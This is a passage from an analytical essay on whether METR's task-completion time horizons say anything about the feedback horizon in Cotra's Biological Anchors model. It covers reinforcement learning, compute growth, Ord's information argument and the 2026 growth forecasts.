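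This gives limited support to the idea that practice on long tasks helps. Competition problems are harder than grade-school problems as well as longer, so some of the gain on them may come from getting better at individual steps. Mathematics problems also give a model all the information it needs at the start, whereas an agent debugging a program has to find information as it works.

How much agents benefit from longer training attempts depends on the task. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, longer attempts helped on a complicated website but made little difference on a simpler one. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trained agents in stages on tasks that take many turns. The agents did well in the kinds of environment they had trained in but still had difficulty adapting to new environments and unfamiliar tools. METR's tasks are varied, so an agent that had learned only to work longer at familiar tasks might improve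 little on them.

Reinforcement learning can also teach skills that are useful for tasks of any length. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which such training made agents better at breaking down tasks, using tools and correcting themselves. The AI Futures Project similarly says that people handle a twenty-year project as a series of smaller ones. If agents could learn to do this from moderately long tasks, they might not need to practice very long ones.

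Some problems arise only in long tasks. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent for jobs that involve long-running experiments and overflow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent on such a job has to choose what to keep in the context window, which it would never have to do when practicing on jobs that fit comfortably.

A direct test of the causal question would train several copies of one pre-trained model with the same amount of compute and the same range of subjects, but give each copy tasks of a different length. Researchers would then measure each copy's task-completion time horizon on new tasks that people had been timed on. Comparing the models that AI companies release can't replace this experiment, because the companies change many things from one model to the next.

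### Why growth sped up after 2024

Measured horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, and training feedback changed at about the same time. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was already well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues suggested that outcome-based reinforcement learning, used to train models to act as agents, might have caused the faster growth. They thought such training was more likely than not to keep growth above its earlier rate, but that the faster growth in 2024 and 2025 might also have been a one-time boost from easy gains.

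*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the boost to end. A company that uses little of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount very quickly, but once the share is sizable, the amount can't grow much faster than the company's total compute. METR's November 2026 update showed no slowdown, which could mean that the share still had room to grow or that something else was driving the trend.

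Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed on four measures. Progress had sped up on METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and Epoch's general capabilities index. Two straight lines fit each of these best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

This ties the acceleration to reasoning models but not to any single feature of them. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at run time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. They also depend on one another. Redwood's three-minute horizon for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning suggests that reasoning at run time lengthens the horizon a great deal, but reinforcement learning taught models to reason productively at length.

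Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, didn't speed up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suspects this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The result would also make sense if tools and repeated attempts caused the gains on the other measures. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

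Practice at long agent tasks does not easily explain faster progress in mathematics, because a mathematics problem needs no tools and may take a person only minutes. But a computer can check answers in both mathematics and software, so the common cause could be a large supply of accurate feedback, however long the episodes are.

#### Scaffolds and teams of agents

A better scaffold can lengthen a measured horizon without any training. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that people were "aggressively experimenting" with scaffolds that coordinate teams of agents. Agents are cheap and patient, so a team of them could do far more documentation and task-tracking than a human team would bother with. She had no measurements of how much this helps, and expected it to matter mostly for projects longer than those METR had tested. Such scaffolds are therefore a more plausible explanation for future growth than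 for the change in 2024.

#### Training data close to the test

Developers may also have trained on work that happens to resemble METR's tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, the leading models that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and their descriptions were public. OpenAI had said that it was targeting both skills in its Codex models. The post argues that METR measured the skills companies were trying hardest to improve, but it doesn't accuse any company of cheating.

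Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much subject matter can affect the measured horizon. It passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. If so, this gap in training shortened the model's horizon, and longer training episodes on other subjects might not have lengthened it.

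The post also argued that METR's curve-fitting method almost guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee replied that a different curve also produced an exponential, and attributed the trend to the data, in which task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a steady rate. The criticism of the choice of tasks held up better. One of the METR paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into the horizon.

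METR has since moved to larger suites with longer tasks, and the faster growth has persisted, so those 14 tasks can't fully explain it. The newer suites still mostly cover subjects that developers care about. Naam found much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google, as one would expect if part of the gain is specific to test-like tasks, though there are other possible explanations.

#### An uneven scale

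Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between two and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in a model adds a lot to its horizon in that range. This may explain some of the early acceleration, because the best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025. It can't explain the growth since then, from about 50 minutes to many hours, because difficulty rises steadily with length for tasks that long.

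#### AI that speeds up AI research

AI doing AI research may be a newer cause of faster progress in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report of November 5 on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI doing AI research. This came too late to explain the change in 2024. It is also compatible with better training feedback as a cause, since designing training tasks and rewards is part of the research that AI now speeds up.

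### More compute with the same feedback

Training compute grew throughout this period. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated its effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by comparing models that differ in size but share a training method. They used two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

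On logarithmic scales, horizon against compute was close to a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for some models having too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

All three sizes of Llama model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, were trained on the same text. The larger models got no slower feedback, yet they had longer task-completion horizons. A longer task-completion horizon therefore doesn't require training on longer episodes, at least in the range these models cover.

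The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from longer episodes, because nobody varied episode length. Whitfill and colleagues treat the horizon as a function of compute multiplied by an "algorithmic" factor, which covers every other improvement in training. The effect of a better reward or a longer episode would be included in that factor and couldn't be measured separately. The two families also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning, and the slope may be different for reasoning models.

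The slope allows a rough estimate of how much of the horizon's growth is not explained by compute. Training compute for the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to an estimate the researchers cite. At a slope of 0.45, that would about double the horizon each year. METR's original trend was a 3.3-fold increase a year, and the researchers' estimate for algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, roughly accounts for the difference. Explaining the recent tenfold annual growth with the same slope would require algorithmic progress of about 35-fold a year.

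Either training methods have improved much faster than before, or the same compute now yields a longer horizon than it did for Llama and Qwen. Reinforcement learning could explain either, and so could longer reasoning at run time, which doesn't count as training compute. The trend may also not be a straight line, since the largest models fell somewhat below the line and a curve with diminishing returns fit the data a little better.

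### Where feedback is slow or unclear

If training feedback shapes what agents can do, agents should be weakest at work that nobody can check quickly. Kinniment and colleagues included such work in METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, the models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both results fit the idea that agents have worse judgment than experts where feedback isn't clear and fast. The second result is more helpful for separating the effect of task length from the effect of unclear feedback. Designing an evaluation is a long project, so a model could fail at it because it lacks practice at long work. Scoring an argument doesn't have to take long, so a model that does it badly more likely lacks good feedback on philosophical judgment, where experts disagree and no program can grade the answer.

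Agents also get less feedback while doing such work. In software, an agent can run a test and see that its last change broke something, but an agent designing an evaluation has no such test. Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. A model trained with perfect feedback might still struggle in such environments, so METR's results can't be attributed to training alone.

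This weakness is shrinking. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The recent models may have learned this from the little expert feedback available, or judgment may improve along with skills that are easier to check. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

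## Errors from reading measured horizons as evidence about training needs

METR publishes task-completion horizons for many leading models, but AI companies reveal little about the feedback their models trained on. People are therefore tempted to use METR's horizons to estimate how much training a transformative model needs.

### Has METR ruled out the "seconds" anchor?

In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander describes the three anchors in Cotra's report as estimates of the compute AGI would take if it needed "a planning horizon of seconds, weeks, or years". He writes that we know from METR that AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours. He concludes that the "seconds" anchor is "ruled out".

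His argument seems to go like this:

1. If the short-horizon anchor is right, an AI that can plan seconds ahead is enough for AGI.
2. METR's measurements show that existing AIs can do tasks much longer than that.
3. Existing AIs are not AGI.
4. So planning seconds ahead is not enough, and the anchor is wrong.

The conclusion follows, and METR's data support the second step. Alexander states the third step later, when he says that nobody has invented AGI yet. The problem is with the first step, because the seconds in Cotra's anchor measure how much experience a model goes through for each useful training signal and don't limit how long a task it can do afterward.

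Cotra writes that developers could do long-horizon training with "much the same types of problems" as in short-horizon training, such as writing code, but give feedback at much longer intervals. A model might spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result.

Alexander had this right four years earlier, in his 2022 review of Cotra's report *Biological Anchors*. He explained the horizon as the time it takes to learn how much reward you got for something, which is one second for a slot machine and perhaps ten years for a company. He thought an AI could learn to write books with a short horizon if good books are mostly good sentences strung together, but would need a long horizon if the only way to learn was to write a whole book and find out whether it was any good. Writing the book takes a person equally long in both cases. If the first case is true, an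 AI trained on short signals could do work that takes people a year, so its ability to do work that takes hours isn't evidence against the short-horizon anchor.

#### What would count against the anchor

The short-horizon anchor makes a prediction about a model nobody has built, one roughly the size of a human brain that would take about 10³¹ FLOP (the median estimate) to train with 2020 algorithms. By Alexander's figures, GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and effective compute has since grown about 10.7-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate gives about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still some 70 times too little to train such a model.

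Today's models provide some evidence against the low end of the anchor's range. If 10²⁹ FLOP of short-horizon training were enough for a transformative model, somebody might well have trained one by now. Cotra made a similar adjustment in 2020, when she gave less weight to very low requirements and so raised the median for her human-lifetime anchor from about 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP. This reasoning compares the training compute a transformative model might require with the compute already used, so it doesn't depend on METR's task lengths.

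#### The other anchors

Alexander also doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years. Most human projects take less than a year or split into parts that do, and he wonders whether the average employee even stays at an AI lab that long. This is a sensible argument about the tasks an AGI must handle, but Cotra argued for a long training-feedback horizon for a reason that doesn't depend on how long people's projects last: it may take months or years to see which of two models is better at learning.

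He then cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that AIs need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously improve themselves. If so, he writes, all three anchors were off by at least a factor of ten. This couldn't be right even if the two horizons were the same quantity, because Cotra's three ranges together cover everything from one second to 32 years, and a few weeks or months falls inside the long range.

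Later in the essay, Alexander doubts that the faster growth in METR's horizons since 2024 explains much of Cotra's error, partly because it was "on a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring". He is right that METR's horizon isn't one of Cotra's parameters, but this undercuts his earlier argument, because a measurement of that horizon can't by itself rule out a value of H.

The mistake has little effect on his main conclusion, which doesn't depend on horizons. He argues that Cotra's forecast was too late mostly because she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year and it grew 10.7-fold. But he is too quick to say that the choice between the horizon anchors hardly matters compared with such growth. The medians of the short and long anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, which is almost seven years of growth even at the faster rate.

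Replies on the forum LessWrong focused on other parts of the essay. One critic argued that letting models reason at length when they run was the sort of new paradigm that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early opponent of Cotra's method, had expected. A commenter answered that very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute. The critic also rejected Alexander's defense that the most extreme anchors cancel out, arguing that if a method produces absurd extremes, its middle estimates are doubtful too.

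#### A more charitable reading

Cotra once connected short training signals with short tasks, in a footnote. She observed that GPT-3 succeeded mostly on tasks that a person could do in under a minute without learning anything new, and called this "consistent with" GPT-3 having a short effective horizon on such tasks. The tasks a model can do may therefore get longer as its training signals get further apart. Alexander could argue that agents can now do hour-long tasks because developers have moved beyond signals a few seconds apart, and that since even these agents aren't AGI, signals a few seconds apart can't be enough to produce it.

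This argument fails however the agents were trained. If they learned mostly from signals about a second apart, then agents can learn much longer tasks from such signals than the footnote suggested, which favors the short-horizon anchor. If they needed much slower feedback, they aren't examples of short-horizon training, and their failings aren't evidence of what a far larger model could learn from it.

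Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't based on a substantially better pre-trained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional pre-training. This is weak evidence against the idea that next-token prediction alone is the most efficient route to transformative AI. It is hardly any evidence against the short-horizon anchor, which allows an average H of up to 17 minutes and so leaves room for a lot of reinforcement learning.

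### Putting 12 hours into Cotra's formula

A more mechanical mistake is to use METR's number as H. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which is 43,200 seconds, and Cotra's formula asks for a horizon in seconds. For a brain-sized model, *Biological Anchors* simplifies the formula to H × 10³⁰ FLOP. With an H of one second, the training run takes

1 × 10³⁰ = 10³⁰ FLOP

With METR's number in place of H, it takes

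43,200 × 10³⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

At Cotra's 2020 prices, the cost rises from $10 trillion to about $430 quadrillion.

The calculation uses a person's working time where the formula needs a model's experience per sample. It also uses the result of a finished training run to estimate what a future run will need. It looks reasonable because both numbers are in seconds.

Using a measured task-completion horizon as the training-feedback horizon has absurd consequences. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the measured horizon four to six times shorter, so it would also reduce the estimated training compute by a factor of four to six. Better agents would make transformative AI look further away, because the estimated compute requirement would grow with their measured horizons. Those horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so effective compute, growing 10.7-fold a year, would need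 roughly two centuries to catch up with the requirement.

METR's number would be the wrong value for H even for an agent trained entirely on 12-hour tasks with one pass or fail at the end. At the rates in the earlier debugging example (50,000 tokens per hour of human work and four tokens per subjective second), one attempt at such a task lasts 150,000 subjective seconds. If it takes ten attempts to get one usable piece of feedback, H is 1.5 million subjective seconds, about 35 times METR's number. If the agent instead learned the same tasks by predicting each token of experts' transcripts, H would be about one subjective second.

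### Has H grown along with measured horizons?

The longest measured horizon rose 180-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, from four minutes to about 12 hours. Over the same period, companies added much more reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. These changes do not show that H grew by a similar factor.

A rough calculation shows why it probably didn't. Suppose pre-training provides one signal per subjective second, and a share s of the model's total experience comes from reinforcement learning on long episodes. These episodes take up a lot of experience but provide very few signals, so nearly all the signals still come from pre-training. The average experience per signal is then approximately

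H ≈ 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of experience from reinforcement learning | Average H |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 subjective seconds |
| 50% | 2 subjective seconds |
| 90% | 10 subjective seconds |
| 99.4% | About 3 subjective minutes |

Episode length doesn't appear in the equation. If a company doubles the length of its episodes and keeps their share of experience the same, it gets half as many signals from them, but those signals were already a negligible part of the total.

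H could have grown 180-fold only if reinforcement learning supplied about 99.4% of the model's experience. According to *METR Time Horizons*, reinforcement learning raised capabilities with only a fraction of total training compute. If a subjective second takes about as much compute in both stages of training, a reinforcement learning share of up to 90% keeps H at or below ten subjective seconds, well inside Cotra's short range.

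This calculation treats H as an average over the whole run, as Cotra's formula does. A forecaster could instead treat reinforcement learning as a separate training problem with a much longer horizon, but METR's chart contains none of the information needed to calculate that horizon.

Measured horizons can also grow for reasons unrelated to feedback spacing. In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein said that exponential growth in money and compute might be the whole cause of the growth. He sees the trend as more like an economic model than an ordinary benchmark, because it results from companies competing to train better models with growing resources. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of at least 10,000 since GPT-2.

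Developers can also add training data that resembles the test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, they could generate it themselves or buy it from companies such as Scale, Mercor and Surge. If the data consist of worked solutions for the model to imitate, the model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon on multi-hour tasks could rise while H stayed near one subjective second.

### What measured horizons can tell us about H

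A measured horizon does provide evidence about H when we also know how the model was trained. Suppose a developer trains an agent only on signals that are at most one subjective minute apart, and the agent succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks. Then a model of that size can learn those tasks with an H of a minute or less. This would make it more plausible that a transformative model could also be trained with an H that short, though it would not prove it.

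Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might simply be too small. When Cotra considered why models in 2020 couldn't learn a new video game as quickly as people, she thought the models might be too small, their training horizons too short, or both.

#### Evidence from next-token prediction

GPT-4 learned almost entirely by predicting the next token, yet it could do about half of the tasks that take a person four minutes. On a curve with β = 1, a four-minute horizon also implies success at about 6% of hour-long tasks. This is some evidence that models can learn longer tasks from short training signals. Later models did much better on hour-long tasks, which adds to this evidence if next-token prediction still made up most of their training.

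People who expected long training horizons to be necessary needn't have been surprised by useful agents. Cotra at first leaned toward that view, but still thought short-horizon models could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient. Her examples included personal assistants, research assistants who look up papers and fix errors in code, and factory workers who tie knots or fold things. Both views predicted useful agents, so the existence of such agents is only weak evidence for one view over the other.

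The two views differ more over whether short signals can produce a model that learns unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. METR's tasks are a poor test of this, because Kwa and colleagues designed them to require little background knowledge of a particular project. Two tasks in the first suite come closer, because they ask the agent to work out a hidden function when every attempt to get information is costly. These were among the hardest tasks of their length for early 2025 models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clear feedback during the task, though it might suggest a weakness at learning new things.

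Longer tasks could be more informative. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a landmark partly because new employees take about that long to become productive, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn what it needs on the job. But a task can be long without requiring the agent to learn anything new. The case for long training horizons would be much weaker if agents trained on short signals could do month-long tasks that forced them to master an unfamiliar field.

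#### Why recent models are harder to use as evidence

Reinforcement learning makes the success of recent models harder to interpret. METR would report the same 12-hour horizon for an agent that had practiced only on ten-minute tasks as for one that had practiced on 12-hour tasks. The first agent would have learned to do work 72 times as long as anything it practiced, which would be strong evidence that developers don't need slow feedback. The second would provide almost no evidence of that.

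Companies can also easily train models on tasks like METR's. As METR points out, any task that a program can grade can become a reinforcement learning environment, and companies train their models extensively in such environments. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about work where good feedback is scarce, which is where needing a long H would hinder training most.

To use a recent model as evidence about H, we would need to know several things about its training:

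| What we would need to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's measured horizon before reinforcement learning | It shows how far next-token prediction got by itself |
| The share of its experience that came from reinforcement learning | It largely determines the average H |
| The length of its episodes and the timing of rewards | They show how much experience it went through before each reward |
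| The number of attempts needed to detect an improvement | Luck can make H much longer than an episode |
| Whether it saw worked solutions to similar long tasks | It may have learned those tasks from feedback on every token |

Measuring a model's horizon before reinforcement learning would be especially useful, but the result could easily mislead. A model that has only been pre-trained may fail because it doesn't know how to act as an agent. Kwa and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model got the format for using its tools wrong even after a reminder. GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to run in their scaffold, so they scored it zero on the longer tasks. If a little training in tool use greatly lengthened a model's measured horizon, most of the ability might have come from pre-training, even though it appeared only after reinforcement learning.

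## Errors from reading the feedback horizon as a limit on agents

People also reason in the opposite direction, from training to what agents will be able to do. Feedback on long work is often slow and expensive, so they conclude that agents won't manage such work until developers have paid for a great deal of that feedback. But we can't infer from slow, expensive feedback how long a task an agent can do, or how much compute a longer one will take.

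### Do agents need month-long practice for month-long work?

There is a serious argument that agents can't do month-long work until somebody trains them on month-long episodes. Some skills matter only in long projects, such as noticing in the third week that a choice made in the first was wrong. An agent can pass every one-hour training job without these skills, so training on those jobs never rewards them. Long training episodes are also hard to supply in the quantities neural networks need. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about GPT-5 added that horizons could hardly double every two months once agents were learning eight-month tasks, since a single attempt might take more than two months.

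The commenter's point depends on how fast the agent works. At the rates in the earlier debugging example, an agent would finish a month of human work in about 30 hours of clock time. Real agents may use far more tokens. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord guessed that o3 used about a million output tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half. At that rate, a month's work would take about 110 million tokens, or 13 days at 100 tokens per second.

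Attempts can run in parallel, so 10,000 of them would also take 13 days. They would use 1.1 trillion tokens, about a ninth of Ord's figure of 10 trillion for GPT-4's pre-training. A large company could afford that for software tasks. Writing thousands of varied month-long tasks with reliable graders might be harder than running them. METR needs far fewer tasks, yet more than six months passed between its warning about its old task suite and its first results from a longer one.

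#### Learning from shorter tasks

Agents can also do longer or harder tasks than they practiced, as GPT-4 and the models in *h1* did, but it is unclear how much longer or harder those tasks can be. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That would refute the rule if OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra only on tasks of a few hours, but would be no evidence against it if OpenAI had used week-long tasks.

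The feedback horizon could limit agents only up to a certain task length. Redwood Research suggests that people use the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of a few years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for a project of several months. On that view, an agent trained on week-long tasks might fail at a three-month project, while one trained on three-month projects could do three-year ones without further practice. The AI Futures Project similarly expects an agent to need more new skills to get from one second to one day than from one year to a hundred thousand years. Both are guesses based on how people work.

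#### Splitting the work

A developer might avoid the problem by having agents split a long project into short tasks. One commenter on Redwood's post described doing all long work this way, in pieces that each take less than a day, including the administrative job of deciding what to do next. Another objected that being able to do every part of a task doesn't mean knowing what the parts are. A third replied that dividing up a project, as a manager does, is itself a fairly short task, so an agent that can handle other tasks of that length might learn it too.

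The third commenter's reply works for projects that somebody can plan in advance. It works less well for METR's typical long task, where each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have listed at the start. The agent has to keep revising the plan based on everything it has tried, and it can't pass on that history in a short brief. Splitting a project also works better when the agent can check each piece before starting the next, because early mistakes otherwise carry over into later pieces.

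#### Results that come late

The argument for long training still holds where results appear late and nobody can check them sooner. Faster chips don't make the results appear sooner when the task is, for example, choosing a research direction or designing software that a different team will have to extend in two years.

A trainer could use old decisions whose results are known, such as research proposals from ten years ago. But the records cover only the results of choices people made, so the trainer can't use them to score an agent that would have chosen something else. The results may also have been in the model's pre-training data. Getting expert opinions is quicker than waiting for results, but the agent then learns what experts find convincing, which may not be what works.

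Even when slow feedback makes a task hard for an agent to learn, the length of the task isn't the obstacle. An expert might choose a research direction in an afternoon and learn five years later whether it was a good choice. An agent could be worse at making that choice than at a programming task that would take a person a month.

### Does a tenfold longer horizon take tenfold more compute?

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the feedback horizon, H. Applying the same scaling to METR's task-completion horizon would wrongly imply that an agent with a ten times longer horizon needs ten times the training compute.

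Growth rates allow a quick check. At Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows each year by a factor of

2^(12 / 3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

If the proportional claim were right, training compute should have grown about as fast.

Estimates of compute growth differ because they count different things. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) relays a figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index for the compute used to train individual models. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* counts all the AI chips available in the world, whatever they are used for. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* counts only the chips sold each quarter. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems.

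| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| METR's horizon, November 2026 estimate | 10-fold (95% interval 5.5 to 52) |
| METR's horizon, original trend from 2019 | 3.3-fold |
| Horizon in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, June 2023 to February 2026 | 5.7-fold |
| Training compute of notable models (Space War) | 5.3-fold |
| World AI computing capacity since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter since 2024 (You) | 2.5-fold |

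On the central estimates, METR's horizon is growing about twice as fast as training compute, which is evidence against the claim that the two are proportional. But at the slow end of METR's interval, they grow at nearly the same rate, as they do on the WeirdML problems. On METR's original trend, the horizon grew more slowly than compute. The change in the ratio of the two growth rates is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed one-to-one rule than the latest figure is.

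Better algorithms could account for the difference. Scott Alexander used an estimate that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which almost exactly matches the recent growth of the horizon. *METR Time Horizons* noted that AI companies' revenue was also growing about tenfold a year, and leaned toward calling the match a coincidence because horizons had historically grown more slowly than effective compute.

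The figure for effective compute is also less reliable than it looks, because growth in compute and growth in efficiency aren't independent factors that a forecaster can measure separately and multiply. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, one design makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

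Counting FLOP can also understate developers' gains. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate agents' attempts. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers may therefore be able to run many more practice episodes than their FLOP totals suggest.

None of this shows how much compute a longer horizon takes when training methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues come closer, because they compared models that share a training method. Their slope of 0.45 implies that a tenfold longer horizon takes

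10^(1 / 0.45) ≈ 170

times the compute. With methods held fixed, the proportional claim is far too optimistic, although the year-by-year record makes it look too pessimistic. Nor would one multiplier suit every length, given the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found.

The check also leaves Cotra's formula untouched, because the task-completion horizon can grow tenfold without any change in H.

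### Ord's argument from information

In a 2025 essay, Ord argued more carefully that long tasks take a lot of training to learn. He compared how many bits of information a model can get from each token in two kinds of training. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, the model is trained on what the next token is. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to only about 3 once it predicts text well. An outcome reward gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, however long it is.

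| Training | Tokens per piece of feedback | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, for most of the run | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Pass or fail on a competition mathematics problem | More than 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Pass or fail on a software task of about 1.5 hours | About 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Ord concluded that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks offers something like a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

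The last row depends on Ord's guess about o3, which METR allowed about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. He also assumed that companies want to train on tasks their agents pass about half the time, so episodes get longer as measured horizons grow. If token use rises in proportion to human working time, a month-long task yields at most one bit per 110 million tokens. Ord quotes Steve Newman, who calls one bit of learning per month a slow way to make progress.

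#### Easier tasks and partial credit

Developers don't have to train at the edge of an agent's ability. Ord notes that results on easier tasks are less informative because they are less surprising. If the agent passes with probability p, the average information in a result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. But easier tasks are usually shorter too. On METR's curve with β = 1, an agent passes 90% of tasks that are a ninth as long as its 50% horizon. If these tasks use a ninth as many tokens, the agent gets about four times as much information per token from them. Ord's calculation is therefore a reason to train on shorter tasks, as long as what the agent learns carries over to longer ones.

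Intermediate rewards can also increase the information gained from an episode. In the debugging example, 50 tests could give up to 50 bits instead of one, though fewer in practice because tests often fail for the same reason. Ord observes that a reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

He also warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, while much of pre-training goes into predicting the exact wording of hastily written online comments. Pre-training also gives a model many abilities it seldom uses, and teaching it when to use them may take relatively few bits.

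#### Depth without breadth

Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning had worked so well, despite providing so little information, because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems reached superhuman level at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for a system to learn another. Next-token prediction, by contrast, covers every subject people write about. Ord therefore expected newer models to show fewer abilities that nobody had trained them for.

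METR's measurements since then can test only part of this. The task-completion horizon has grown roughly 22-fold, from 110 minutes for o3 to about a work week. If episodes lengthened in proportion, the limit on information per token fell by a similar factor, yet the horizon's growth didn't slow. Either the limit wasn't what held agents back, or developers got around it with shorter tasks, richer rewards or more compute. The horizon is weak evidence about breadth, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, where companies train hardest.

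### The slowdown predicted for 2026

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, used the cost of reinforcement learning to forecast when growth in time horizons would slow. Its best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027.

As an invented example, suppose a company raises the share of its training compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% within a year, while its total compute grows 5.3-fold. Its reinforcement learning compute then grows 265-fold. The next year, even if the company gave up pre-training altogether, its reinforcement learning compute could grow only 10.6-fold, and after that only as fast as the total. According to the post, the rapid phase could probably not last much more than another year.

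In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reached a similar view from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times the compute to answer improved its results about as much as training it with 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford to increase reinforcement learning compute that much only because they had started with very little. Ord expected most later gains to require much longer reasoning at run time, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

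The November 2026 estimate goes against the forecast so far, because METR's 95% interval for the doubling time excludes seven months. The horizons themselves also go against it. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every seven months would have brought the longest horizon to about 16 hours a year later. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 49 hours, which is longer than a work week of about 40 hours.

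This second comparison is rough, because the two estimates come from different task suites and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 extended to 20 hours. If the model's true horizon was 12 hours, the slow trend would also have produced a horizon of about 40 hours. A fitted doubling time averages over a period, so it can hide a slowdown that began in the last few months.

The post had checked METR's trend against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows no slowdown either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

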